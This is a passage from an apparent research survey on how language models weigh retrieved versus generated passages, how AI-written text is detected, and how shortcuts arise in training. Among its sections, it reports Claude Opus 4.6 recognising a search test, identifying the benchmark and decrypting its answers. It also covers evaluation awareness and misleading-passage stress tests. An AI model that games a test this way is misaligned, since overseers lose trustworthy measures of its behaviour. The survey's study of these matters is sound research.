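Length is an unlikely cause, since the two kinds of passage differed in length by less than 3% on average. A model's tendency to favor its own writing explains at most part of the preference. GPT-3.5 had a DiffGR of 0.66 with its own passages and 0.58 with Llama 2 13B's. Llama 2 13B had 0.60 with its own and 0.42 with GPT-3.5's. These comparisons are rough because the selection left a different set of questions for each pair of models.

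Tan and colleagues also tested whether readers chose generated passages because those passages agreed with the reader's memory. On questions where the reader's answer without any passage differed from the answers in both passages, the preference for generated passages barely changed. Confirmation bias is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. The test doesn't rule it out, because a model may have a weak memory of a name it writes in a passage, even if it gives another name when asked directly.

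Similarity to the question may better explain the preference for generated passages. On TriviaQA questions where the generated passage was wrong, it still shared about twice as much wording with the question as the retrieved passage did (overlap of 0.37 against 0.18). When Tan and colleagues sorted the questions into five groups by the size of this gap, the preference was generally stronger in groups with larger gaps. This is only a correlation. They tried to vary similarity directly, but found it hard to make a model write a passage that answered a question without resembling it. The more similar passages also tended to answer more plainly, which makes the effect of similarity hard to separate from that of directness.

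Tan and colleagues could test the effect of completeness by experiment. Retrieval systems often cut articles into chunks of fixed length, which may begin or end in the middle of a thought, whereas a model asked for 100 words writes a finished passage. Tan and colleagues had models write longer texts, then cut these to the same length as the finished passages, either at the end of a sentence or at any point. They kept only the questions to which the finished and cut versions were about equally similar.

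On Natural Questions, cutting text off at the end of a sentence lowered GPT-3.5's DiffGR from 0.75 to 0.49 and Llama 2 13B's from 0.61 to 0.26. Cutting it off in mid-sentence made little further difference, so incomplete ideas seem to matter more than incomplete sentences. On TriviaQA, GPT-3.5's DiffGR fell only from 0.64 to 0.58.

Completeness therefore explains part of the preference, though how much varies. The cut passages were still more similar to the question than the retrieved ones, so similarity, directness or origin could explain the rest. Isolating the effect of origin would have required human-written passages as complete and direct as the generated ones.

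### Web paragraphs with one feature changed

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) tested models on competing paragraphs from real web pages. GPT-4 wrote disputed yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, and Google searches supplied pages on both sides. Each prompt gave the model one paragraph for "yes" and one for "no", with instructions to use only the text, and each pair appeared in both orders. A paragraph's win rate is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer that paragraph supports. For Llama 2, the dataset had 238 questions and 2,208 paragraphs.

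Every reader except GPT-4 more often favored paragraphs that a retriever scored as more similar to the question. Readability and the number of different words made no difference. Similarity to the question can thus matter even when neither passage was written for a test, although overlap with the claim was only a weak predictor on DRUID.

Wan and colleagues then edited the "yes" paragraphs and measured the change in win rate. For comparison, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a paragraph, which should have little effect on its style or relevance. Adding a first line that named the question raised the win rate substantially, although the line contained no evidence and took no side. Adding keywords, or a sentence that made the paragraph's position obvious, also raised it. Adding scientific references or more information, or rewriting the paragraph to sound objective, had no effect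 or lowered the win rate.

Claude Instant, an early Anthropic model, made most of these edits, so many edited paragraphs also differed in origin from the paragraphs they competed with. If the tested models had strongly preferred model-written text, the complete rewrites should have gained the most, but they did not. The line naming the question was a fixed phrase that no model wrote, so it is good evidence that fit with the question has its own effect. The effect of directness is less certain, because a model wrote the sentence that made a paragraph's position obvious, and that sentence may have echoed the question. Some edits also made paragraphs longer, and Claude Instant was one of the models tested.

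When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing a paragraph was, the ratings were only weakly related to the win rates. Researchers therefore need to measure how passages change a model's answers and cannot rely on the model's own ratings.

### Independent sources and paraphrases

Searches usually return several documents, and some may repeat the same source. Two independent reports should count for more than two versions of one report. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) tested whether models weigh them this way, using 1,635 disputed questions and 15,058 web documents. A model first answered without evidence, then received documents that opposed its answer. These were either different web documents or paraphrases of a single one, written by a version of GPT-4o. The table shows how often the answer changed in a random sample of 200 questions.

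| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini-2.5-FL | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

When an answer changed, it took 1.3 to 1.5 different documents on average, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases. But paraphrases became more effective than different documents as the number of documents grew. Naphade compares this to the illusory truth effect, people's tendency to rate a statement as more truthful after hearing it repeatedly.

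Factors other than repetition could explain the result. A model wrote all the paraphrases, while the other documents came from the web, so the two sets differed in origin as well as independence. The paraphrases also kept to one line of argument, whereas the web documents varied in quality, and automated judges had rated three quarters of them weak. Each side of a question had fewer than five web documents on average, but a model can write any number of paraphrases. If the series of paraphrases were longer, they had more chances to change an answer. A better-controlled test would use equal numbers of both and have the same model paraphrase the independent documents too.

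Repetition had less effect when the model began with one document on each side. In this setup, Llama 3.1 70B responded more to different documents than to paraphrases, though some smaller models still sometimes favoured paraphrases. A benchmark that presents only one side could therefore overstate how easily repetition sways a model whose search returns both sides.

### Plausibility and the task

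In *Task Matters*, Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025) varied how plausible a contradicting passage was and what the model had to do with it. The plausible passages came from Wan and colleagues' web paragraphs and from WikiContradict. GPT-4o produced the implausible ones by taking passages that agreed with the model's own answer and rewriting them to be far-fetched. In one, a dance party caused the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars.

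A later version of the study includes GPT-5.2. When told to answer from its own knowledge, the model was correct 89.2% of the time if the passage agreed with that knowledge, 71.8% if the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7% if the contradiction was plausible. When told to answer from the passage alone, it was about 31 percentage points less accurate with implausible passages than with passages that agreed with its knowledge. Contradictions made little difference when models only had to copy a sentence from the passage. Scores for how closely a model follows its evidence therefore depend on the task as well as the text.

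Here the plausible passages were existing text and the implausible ones were model rewrites. A preference for generated text would have made GPT-5.2 more likely to believe the implausible passages, but they misled it less than the plausible ones did, so plausibility evidently outweighed any such preference. The experiment can't measure how strong that preference was, if it existed, because plausibility and origin changed together. The rewriting may also have changed how direct the passages were and how well they fit the question.

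Sun and colleagues also separated the effect of an explanation from that of extra length. They added an explanation to some contradicting passages and repeated the text of others until they were about the same length. Repetition was at least as effective as an explanation at making models follow the passage. Because the text was repeated word for word, without a model rewording it, the result supports Naphade's view that repetition has an effect of its own.

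### True and false passages by the same writer

Lai and Huang (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash write every passage in *FutureBench* so that the passages would not differ in origin. Each of the 3,629 questions about dated events has three passages of similar length, written in the style of a news report. One supports the right answer, one supports a false answer, and one leaves the question open. None of the six reader models was a Gemini model, so none read its own writing.

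When the prompt let models rely on their own knowledge, GPT-5.1 gave the planted false answer to 42.7% of questions about events before its training cutoff. OpenAI's o4-mini did so for 33.9%, and three other models for about 80%. Another prompt told models to check whether the passage was sufficient and trustworthy, then either answer from it or abstain. With this prompt, the rate rose to 74.8% for GPT-5.1 and 87.0% for o4-mini.

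The checking prompt had the model check whether the passage was relevant, consistent and detailed enough, but a fluent false report can meet all three conditions. It also gave the passage priority over the model's memory. The prompt made GPT-5.1 abstain more often on true passages, and the model's accuracy on them fell from 92.3% to 62.5%.

Lai and Huang then tried a prompt that warned of misleading passages and told the model to trust its own knowledge first. Under the checking prompt, GPT-5.1 had abandoned a correct answer for the planted one on 552 questions. With the new prompt, it answered 546 of them correctly. The passages stayed the same, so the instructions alone caused these changes.

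Models had little knowledge of events after their cutoffs. With the first prompt, five of the six gave the planted answer more than 80% of the time, and the sixth gave it 71.6% of the time. The checking prompt raised this rate only for o4-mini. A model's resistance to false passages about older events is therefore a weak predictor of how it will handle recent news.

The true and false passages share a writer, length and style, so these can't explain why a reader treats them differently. But this doesn't show why the readers followed the false passages so often. Every false passage was generated by a model to answer its question, so origin, directness and fit could all have contributed. There were no passages written by people for comparison, so the rates may not apply to web pages.

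### Changing a single assertion

*RAG-Stress* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2026) starts from a passage that supports the right answer and changes one assertion, leaving the rest the same. In an invented example, "The Aster Institute was founded in Northbridge in 1984" becomes a sentence about Southbridge.

A wholly generated false document may change the answer along with the author, the length, the number of supporting details, how plainly the text states its answer and how closely it echoes the question. Any of these changes could explain why a reader follows it. In an edited pair, both versions have nearly the same words, length, directness and fit with the question. The surrounding text has the same origin in both, and neither version is an essay the reader wrote from memory. Any difference in response must therefore come from the changed assertion, including any clash it creates with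 the reader's knowledge or the rest of the passage.

Six annotators reviewed 1,000 edited passages to check for that last possibility, which is the weakness Xie and colleagues found in swapped names. They judged whether each passage supported the false answer, kept the relation in the question, read fluently and contained no trace of the right answer. Of the passages, 88.1% met all four criteria. Excluding the rest hardly changed the effect of the instructions, so flawed edits probably don't explain that effect.

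The main measure, the misleading rate, covers only the questions a model answers correctly without documents. It is the share of these for which the model gives the planted answer after reading the edited passage. One prompt told the model to treat the documents as the primary source of truth even if they appeared mistaken. The other told it to prefer its own knowledge when the documents conflicted with well-known facts. The table gives averages for the fifteen systems on TriviaQA.

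| Systems | Documents first | Own knowledge first |
|---|---|---|
| Seven models used through an API, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 9.8% |
| Four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters | 37.0% | 24.5% |
| Four agents trained to search | 48.0% | 37.6% |

The search agents were the easiest to mislead, even when told to favour their own knowledge. Training to search may have taught them to rely on documents, but that training is not the only difference between them and the other systems.

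GPT-5.6's rates of about 20% and 8% are well below GPT-5.1's in FutureBench. One possible reason is that wholly generated passages are more persuasive than edited ones, as they were in Xie and colleagues' experiment. But the two benchmarks also differ in their models, questions and prompts. RAG-Stress leaves the other documents in the prompt unedited, and some may support the right answer.

Zhou and colleagues also moved the key assertion within the passage. With the documents-first prompt, the average misleading rate on TriviaQA was 31.4% with the assertion near the beginning, 30.3% in the middle and 37.0% at the end. A follow-up with two models confirmed the difference between the end and the middle but found no clear difference between the beginning and the middle. Generated passages often open with their answer, but these results suggest that this position gives them no particular advantage.

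Keeping origin constant rules it out as an explanation, but also makes its effect impossible to measure. A researcher could measure it by making the same edit to a human-written passage and to a model's paraphrase of it, with length, directness and fit held equal. If the tested models followed the edited paraphrase more often, origin would be a much more likely cause than in any of the experiments above.

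## How generated text reveals its origin, and who notices

A model can react to a document's origin only if something in the document reveals it. These signs range from single words to web addresses. Classifiers detect them well under favourable conditions, but most people miss them. Language models often identify artificial material when asked to look for it. There is much less evidence that they do so unprompted or answer differently as a result.

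### Signs of origin, from words to web addresses

Suppose researchers invent a question about when the lighthouse at Harnow closed and ask a language model to write pages that support the answer 1974. One page might read, "The closure underscores the lighthouse's crucial role in the rich tapestry of coastal life." Favourite words like these are the best-known signs that a model wrote a text. In *Analyzing Students' Statistics Writing*, Colando, Franke and colleagues (2026) cite a finding that two OpenAI models used words such as "tapestry" and "intricate" more than 100 times as often as people. They also collected reports from an introductory statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University. The verb "underscore" did not occur in 691 reports from 2021 and 2022, but occurred 35 times in 758 reports from 2024 and 2025.

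A single word is weak evidence that a model wrote a text. Wikipedia editors keep a list of common signs, and FlowingData's *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia* (2025) repeats their caution that models learned to write from people, including Wikipedia's own editors. Word use also changes over time. Colando and colleagues cite a study of British psychology students in which eight words linked to ChatGPT became much more common between 2023 and 2024, then declined in 2025, possibly because students were hiding their use of ChatGPT.

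Text can be predictable without containing any of the words that language models overuse. In "The lighthouse stood as a beacon of hope for generations of sailors", most words are fairly easy to guess from the words before them. "The lamp room leaked, so the council gave up on it" is harder to guess. A language model would probably give the first sentence a lower perplexity, which also affects how some retrievers rank documents.

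Grammatical signs of a model's writing are harder to spot than signs in its vocabulary. For example, "The lighthouse closed in 1974, marking the end of an era and highlighting the modernisation of navigation" has two clauses that begin with an "-ing" verb, and a nominalisation, a noun formed from a verb or adjective ("modernisation"). *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (Abbas, 2025) summarises a comparison in which chat models used such clauses two to five times as often as people, and nominalisations 1.5 to 2 times as often. The student reports from before ChatGPT had more first-person pronouns, contractions and sentences beginning "there are".

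The structure of a text can also show that a model wrote it. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, asked experienced users of language models to explain how they recognised generated articles. They most often mentioned words that models favour, followed closely by formulaic sentences and structures, including vague, optimistic endings. A generated page might end, for example, "Today, the lighthouse continues to inspire visitors, and its future looks bright." Some users also noticed that models vary "says" with "notes" or "explains", while human writers repeat it.

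A generated page can look natural by itself but resemble the other pages in its collection too closely. If the model also wrote pages about fifty other lighthouses, each might give the location, then the date of closure, then a line about the building's legacy. In *Human Texts Are Outliers*, Zeng, Tang and colleagues (2025) converted texts into lists of numbers and measured the distances between them. The average distance was 0.30 among generated texts and 0.47 among human-written ones. On a second dataset, which includes texts altered to evade detectors, the averages were 0.19 and 0.87. The program that produced the numbers had learned to give similar texts similar numbers, which may have widened the gap between the averages. Still, documents that one model writes from one prompt probably vary even less than a mixture from many models.

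Generated documents also tend to answer the question too directly. A lighthouse keeper's diary that opens with "The lighthouse at Harnow closed permanently in 1974" would be suspicious, because a keeper would have no reason to write that. A real diary might describe the last night on duty and leave the reader to infer that the lighthouse closed. The same sentence would be ordinary in an encyclopedia entry, so directness is a sign of generated text only when it doesn't suit the type of document.

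Sometimes part of the exchange with the model remains in the text, such as "Certainly! Here is a newspaper report supporting the answer 1974." The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing according to Wikipedia editors* lists phrases that people have accidentally pasted into articles, including "I hope this helps", "Up to my last training update" and "as an AI language model". These phrases are much stronger evidence of generated text than a word that models overuse, and a simple text search will find most of them.

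The last group of signs is in the metadata. The Harnow page might name a publisher that doesn't exist, have no date and cite a book with an invalid ISBN. The last digit of an ISBN depends on the others, so a made-up number has a one-in-ten chance of being valid. Wikipedia editors also look for broken links that are missing from the Internet Archive. Some tests generate metadata too. *DeepStress* (2026), which tests search agents, generates search results, each with a source address, a title and a text. An agent that can open web pages could discover that an invented address leads nowhere, even if the text seems natural.

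### Classifiers and other detectors

Colando and colleagues trained a simple classifier on 66 features of grammar and style, such as average word length and the rate of first-person pronouns. It sorted texts into three groups: student reports from before ChatGPT, articles by statistics experts, and academic prose by four language models. It misclassified eight of the 1,470 texts held out from training (99.46% accuracy) and never labeled a student report as generated text.

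This accuracy overstates how easy detection would be in a benchmark. The coursework consisted of statistics reports, while each model continued the first 500 words of a published research article from any field, so the classifier could tell them apart partly by genre. Generated texts also made up about 83% of the test set, so a classifier that called everything generated would have scored about 83%. Comparing the models with the experts, who also wrote for publication, was a fairer test. The classifier made only three mistakes there, although the topics still differed.

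Abbas controlled for genre and topic, using texts from the same collection of articles and other writing. Each of 600 items had a 500-word opening by a person and two continuations, one by the same person and one by a model. One method chose the continuation closer in style to the opening. The other asked GPT-4o which continuation a person had written. The table shows how often each method was right, where guessing would give 50%.

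| Kind of text | Style comparison, GPT-4o text | Asking GPT-4o, GPT-4o text | Style comparison, Llama text | Asking GPT-4o, Llama text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academic | 55% | 73% | 55% | 87% |
| Fiction | 70% | 96% | 67% | 100% |
| News | 84% | 67% | 88% | 85% |
| Blogs | 85% | 69% | 85% | 95% |
| TV and film scripts | 95% | 68% | 88% | 91% |
| Podcast transcripts | 100% | 33% | 100% | 50% |
| All | 82% | 68% | 81% | 85% |

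On academic prose, the style comparison was barely better than guessing. The method wasn't trained for this task, so its score isn't directly comparable with the 99.46%, but the result suggests that detection gets harder when both texts cover the same subject in the same genre. GPT-4o may have done well on fiction partly because the novels and stories were in the public domain, and it could have seen them in training or recognised them as old.

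In the podcast test, GPT-4o mistook its own continuation for the human one two times out of three, well above chance. It evidently responded to a difference between the texts, perhaps by treating tidier speech as human. A model can therefore respond consistently to a sign of origin even when it attributes the text to the wrong source.

A model used as a detector may miss text by a newer model. When Russell and colleagues asked GPT-4o whether articles were generated, it identified all 30 written by GPT-4o and all 30 in a separate batch of paraphrased GPT-4o articles. It identified only 17 of 30 articles by o1-pro, a later OpenAI model, and 2 of 30 that o1-pro had written with instructions to sound human.

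*Beyond Easy Wins* (Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee, 2025) examined more systematically where detectors fail. Its benchmark, SHIELD, has 87,500 human-written documents in seven styles, from news to product reviews, and 612,500 versions of them rephrased by seven small open models. Researchers usually summarise a detector's performance as AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen generated text a higher score than a randomly chosen human-written one. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUROC of 1.

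AUROC measures a detector's performance at every threshold, including ones that would flag half of all human writing. SHIELD adds a weighted version, in which the weight halves with each five-percentage-point rise in the share of human-written text wrongly flagged. Random guessing scores about 0.07 on this scale. The table covers texts by Llama 3.1 8B, before and after a program replaced randomly selected words with others that fit the context.

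| Detector | AUROC, original | AUROC, words replaced | Weighted, original | Weighted, words replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binoculars | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.48 |
| Log-likelihood | 0.82 | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.08 |
| Radar | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 0.52 |

The log-likelihood detector measures only how predictable a text is. Its AUROC fell below 0.5, presumably because the new words made generated text less predictable than human writing. The first three detectors rely on measures of predictability, and their scores dropped even when the program replaced a tenth of the content words. Radar, which was trained on paraphrased text, scored higher.

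A fixed threshold is a problem even with unedited text. The stability score that Ayoobi and colleagues report for Binoculars implies that, with the best threshold for each writing style, the share of human texts it wrongly flagged had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points across styles. A threshold that suits news could therefore flag many more human-written product reviews, or miss many more generated ones. The study covers only small open models, so these figures may not apply to text from larger ones. Even so, a benchmark maker who runs a detector over the documents and finds nothing hasn't shown that they are free of signs of their origin.

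Human writing is also changing. Colando and colleagues found that student reports have moved towards the style of language models, especially in their introductions and conclusions. Some students presumably used a model, while others may have picked up the style from reading. A sign that distinguished generated text from human text in 2022 may now be common in the pages a search returns.

### People

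*Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) reports 2,318 judgments of news items by 1,054 people. Participants rated each item on a scale from certainly machine-written to certainly human-written. Their average ratings hardly differed between generated and human-written items. The generated items came from six models, the newest being GPT-4o, and none of the models was significantly easier to identify than the others.

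The study is weaker evidence than its size suggests. About 98% of the items were generated, so if people judged all items equally often, only about 46 of the 2,318 judgments concerned human-written text. That is too few to rule out a moderate ability to tell it from generated text. The figures are also inconsistent, because the paper gives a minimum of five items per participant, but the total comes to about two judgments each.

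Russell and colleagues collected 150 human-written articles and 150 generated ones with the same titles. On the first 60, four people who did not use language models for writing caught 57% of the generated articles but wrongly flagged about half of the human ones. They did little better than guessing, though they were confident in their answers. They tended to treat any unusual word or neutral tone as a sign of a machine, and they expected models to make more grammatical mistakes than people, though models make fewer.

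Five people who often used language models for writing did far better. On the same articles, they caught 93% of the generated ones and wrongly flagged about 4% of the human-written ones. Over all 300 articles, their majority vote was wrong only once, although the later batches included paraphrased articles and ones written to sound human. Individual accuracy varied widely, and one person caught only 5 of the 30 ordinary o1-pro articles and none of the 30 written to sound human.

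The results from these five show what practised readers can do, not how well readers typically do. The researchers recruited four of them because their backgrounds resembled that of the first, who had done almost perfectly. The readers also knew that they were looking for generated text and had whole articles to examine. Other studies of experienced readers have had mixed results. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), expert annotators were right 87.6% of the time on about 9,000 examples in several languages. In *LLM or Human?* (2026), readers with expertise in machine learning had difficulty identifying generated research abstracts, so expertise in a subject evidently doesn't guarantee familiarity with how models write about it.

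People who check a benchmark's documents usually judge whether a passage is fluent and supports its label, not who wrote it, so their approval is poor evidence that the documents show no signs of being generated. Prompts can remove some of these signs. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* found that a prompt explaining the differences between human and generated text fully or partly removed them in more than half of cases.

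### How weak signs add up

A sign that people miss when reading one document at a time can still affect a test, because a benchmark may contain thousands of documents. In the student reports, the verb "enhance" rose from 14 uses before ChatGPT to 122 in 2024 and 2025. The later figure is still only about one use for every six reports, so the word would tell a teacher almost nothing about a single report, but the increase is obvious across the whole collection.

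The same effect can occur within a single question. Suppose a sign indicates the correct origin for 60% of documents and the wrong one for the other 40%. For one document, this is only slightly better than tossing a coin. Now suppose a system receives 25 documents that all have the same origin, and goes with whichever origin the sign indicates for most of them. It will be right if the sign is right for at least 13 of the 25. If the documents are independent, the probability is

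P = Σ C(25, k) × 0.6ᵏ × 0.4²⁵⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 13 to k = 25,

where C(25, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents out of 25. The result is about 0.85. With five documents it would be 0.68, and with 101 it would be about 0.98.

Real documents are rarely independent. If one prompt produces pages without the sign, all 25 pages may lack it, and the vote will be little better than a judgment from one page. But documents usually carry several signs, and a system can combine them.

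Even a single document per question can distort a score. In a hypothetical benchmark of 1,000 two-way questions where generated passages always support the false answer, a reader that ignored the content and relied on a sign of origin that is right 60% of the time would answer about 600 correctly, compared with 500 by guessing. That difference is about six times the standard error, so it would look like a real ability.

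### Do models notice artificial material?

A model might also notice that the whole situation is artificial and behave differently, which would make its score a weaker guide to how it behaves in real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise a test when asked. They collected 746 transcripts of chats and agent sessions, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each of twelve models answered up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether the user was trying to solve an actual problem. A transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to a test.

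All twelve models were much better than chance at telling test transcripts from real ones. Their AUROC, here the probability that a test transcript scores higher than a real one, ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than older ones from the same company. Differences in format may have helped somewhat, since chats made up 76% of the test transcripts but 56% of the real ones.

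Li and colleagues had six models judge how test-like real coding sessions seemed, using sessions that the same six models had taken part in. The identity of the model in the session explained 11.25% of the variation in scores, though it should have made no difference because all the sessions were real. All six judges found sessions with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like. Most of the effect came from the models' style rather than from what users had asked them to do, and the effect persisted after another model had rewritten up to nine messages at the end of a session. Models evidently use style when they judge whether material is artificial, and it can mislead them. Documents by different models might likewise seem artificial to different degrees, though the study did not test this.

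The questions specified what to look for, so the scores measure what models can recognise when prompted rather than what they notice while working. Lim and Neo (2026), in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, looked for suspicion that models expressed without being asked. They cut real coding sessions partway through and had a model continue them by playing the user and supplying the results of the agent's commands. The continuation put the agent in a revealing situation, such as finding a colleague's password after its own had failed.

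To measure realism, a judge model compared each of 90 continued sessions with real ones and chose the more realistic. The continued sessions won 42% of the comparisons and the original sessions won 43%, so continuing them barely reduced their realism. Sessions that a model had invented from scratch won 29%. The 90 sessions continued just ten originals, and each included some real text, so the comparison does not show that a model's additions would look as natural without that context.

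In five of the 900 continued sessions, the agents voiced a suspicion of being tested, and they were unsure each time. The rate was no higher than in real sessions, where one in 100 contained such a remark. In one of the five, Moonshot's Kimi K3 commented that an invented file identifier looked like a "fake mocked value". The low rate is weak evidence that the agents suspected nothing, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it. Lim and Neo also did not compare the agents' behaviour in realistic and unrealistic versions of the same session, so their results don't show how much realism changes what agents do.

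Both studies concern conversations and agent sessions, and neither tests how a reader treats retrieved documents. The closest test with search results is in *Welcome to the Age of Agent Ads* (Davidson, Šakota and colleagues, 2026). When asked directly, most models identified fabricated snippets as fake in 98–100% of trials. But while doing a task, they pointed out the manipulation in at most 10% of their explanations, and the snippets still swayed some of the models. The test measured whether models recognized false content, not whether they recognized model-written text. It included no human-written fabrications for comparison, so it can't show whether signs of origin helped the models identify the fakes.

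None of this establishes that readers answer differently because they notice that a model wrote a document. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 saw through an AI test* describes a clear case of a model acting on a suspicion during a search test, but the suspicion came from the unusual structure of a question, so realistic documents would not have hidden the test. The model then worked out which benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

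## How a sign of origin becomes a shortcut in training

A model can react to a document's origin without inferring anything about it. If false statements in its training data usually appear in generated text, the model can learn to link the two because the link helps it predict the labels. The mathematics of a common training method explains why, and researchers have found similar shortcuts in fact-checking models and false-news detectors.

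### What contrastive training rewards

Many retrievers learn through contrastive training. At each step the model receives a query and several passages, one of which matches the query, and training raises the score of the match relative to the others. Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, work out what score such a model would learn under ideal conditions:

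1. Take a query q and a set of passages. A random position holds a passage from p₊(d | q), the distribution of passages that match the query. The other positions hold passages from p₋(d), the distribution of non-matching ones.
2. The model gives each passage a score s(q, d) and turns the scores into probabilities. Its probability that passage i is the match is πᵢ = exp(s(q, dᵢ)) / Σⱼ exp(s(q, dⱼ)). The loss is −log π for the actual match, so confident mistakes are costly.
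3. The average loss is lowest when each πᵢ equals Pᵢ, the true probability that passage i is the match, given the whole set. Any other guess adds a penalty.
4. By Bayes' rule, Pᵢ is proportional to p₊(dᵢ | q) times the product of p₋(dⱼ) for all the other passages. Dividing by the product of p₋ for all passages, which is the same whichever one is the match, leaves p₊(dᵢ | q) / p₋(dᵢ).

The exponential of the score must be proportional to the same ratio, so the best possible score is

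s*(q, d) = log [p₊(d | q) / p₋(d)] + C(q).

C(q) is the same for every passage, so it doesn't affect the ranking. The rest is the log of a density ratio, which measures how much more common a passage is among matches than among non-matches. Any feature that separates the two groups can raise or lower this ratio, even if the feature is unrelated to the query.

To see how style gets in, describe each passage by its meaning M and its surface features A, such as fluency and choice of words. The probability of a passage is then the probability of its meaning times the probability of its surface given that meaning, and the score splits in two:

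s*(q, d) = log [p₊(M | q) / p₋(M)] + log [p₊(A | q, M) / p₋(A | M)] + C(q).

The surface term is zero if a given style is equally common among matching and non-matching passages with the same meaning. If it is three times as common among the matches, it adds log 3, or about 1.1, to the score. This term still depends on the meaning and the query. Huang and colleagues simplify it by assuming that small changes in style have roughly the same effect whatever the passage is about:

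s*(q, d) ≈ meaning score(q, M) + surface score(q, A).

The derivation assumes unlimited data, a model flexible enough to learn any scoring function, and non-matching passages that don't depend on the query. Many retrievers instead train on "hard negatives", passages that resemble the query without answering it. The density ratio still applies, with p₋(d | q) in place of p₋(d). Real models have limited data and flexibility, so the formula gives the direction of training's effect on a model but not its size.

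Huang and colleagues found that the matching passages in a widely used training set are more predictable than the rest, a trait they share with generated text. But they compared whole pools of passages, while the theory's surface term concerns passages with the same meaning. The finding makes a shortcut plausible, but only experiments on retrievers can show whether one forms.

A classifier that learns to label documents true or false has a similar optimum. Its best estimate of the log odds that a document is false is

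log [p(false) / p(true)] + log [p(d | false) / p(d | true)].

A sign of origin helps the classifier more when the content is harder to judge, and would not help at all if the classifier could always judge the content correctly.

### Scoring 86% without checking a fact

A hypothetical benchmark has 2,000 documents, half of them false. A language model wrote 90% of the false documents and 10% of the true ones. A simple rule labels a document false whenever it looks generated, and is right about the document's origin 95% of the time.

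| Documents | Number | Rule answers "false" | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, generated | 900 | 855 | 855 |
| False, human-written | 100 | 5 | 5 |
| True, generated | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| True, human-written | 900 | 45 | 855 |

The rule gets 1,720 documents right, or 86%, without checking a single fact. In general, let a be the rule's accuracy at recognising origin, and m the share of documents whose origin matches their label as the rule expects. The rule's score is

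a × m + (1 − a) × (1 − m).

In this example, the score is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86, or 86%. If half of the true documents and half of the false ones are generated, m is 0.5 and the score is 50%, however well the rule recognises origin. If most of the true documents are generated and most of the false ones are human-written, so that m is 0.1, the score is 14%.

### Whether rankings stay fair

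A benchmark like this can rank systems unfairly as well as score them too high, because its flaws don't necessarily affect all systems equally. Suppose a system applies the origin rule to a random share u of the documents and judges the rest by their content, with accuracy c. Its score on the original benchmark is 0.86u + c(1 − u). Once origin no longer predicts truth, its score falls by 0.36u, to 0.50u + c(1 − u). Two systems therefore lose the same amount only if they rely on origin equally.

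Suppose two systems both judge content with 80% accuracy, but one of them uses the origin rule instead on half of the documents. That system ranks first on the original benchmark, with 83% against 80%. After the correction, it scores 65%, while the other still scores 80%.

Systems seem to differ in how they respond to origin. Huang and colleagues tested 13 retrievers on the same collections and found that some mostly favoured generated passages, while others mostly favoured human-written ones. The defence is more plausible for systems that never trained on the benchmark's data, because they could not have learned its particular link between origin and truth, though they may have learned a similar one elsewhere.

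### Fact-checking models that ignored the evidence

The best-known shortcut in fact-checking came from human writers. FEVER is a large dataset of claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia, and a model must decide whether the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT, an early language model, on the claims alone. It scored 61.7%, compared with 33.3% for always giving the same answer, and was only about 8 points behind the leading system that read the evidence.

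Much of this was due to how annotators wrote the false claims. They often negated true statements, so 83% of the uses of "did not" in the training claims, and 90% of the uses of "yet to", were in refuted claims. BERT's earlier training on Wikipedia could also have helped. To check this, Schuster and colleagues trained an older kind of model on the claims, representing each word with random starting numbers instead of numbers learned from other text. It reached 54.1%, compared with 57.3% for the version with learned numbers, so prior knowledge was probably not the main reason.

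They then wrote new pairs so that no phrase alone revealed the label. For example, one original pair has the claim "Tim Roth is an English actor" and evidence that he is English. The new pair has the claim that he is American and evidence that he is. Combining each claim with each piece of evidence gives four pairs, two supported and two refuted. Every claim and every piece of evidence occurs once with each label, so a model has to compare the claim with the evidence.

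Three models that had scored 81% to 86% on FEVER's supported and refuted claims scored 56% to 59% on the new pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had started from pairs that one of the three got right, which may exaggerate that model's drop. Giving more weight in training to claims that went against the pattern, such as supported claims containing "did not", raised two models' scores on the new pairs by about 3 points. The reweighting also lowered their scores on the original data, where the shortcut still worked.

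Later methods recovered more of the loss. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) first trains a weak model, which learns the easy patterns, and then trains the main model in combination with it, so that the main model gains less from repeating those patterns. This raised BERT's score on the balanced pairs from 55.1% to 60.0%, but lowered its FEVER score from 85.6% to 82.0%. The best earlier method in the same comparison reached 66.3% on the balanced pairs. None of these methods came close to the original score, which suggests that much of that score depended on the shortcut.

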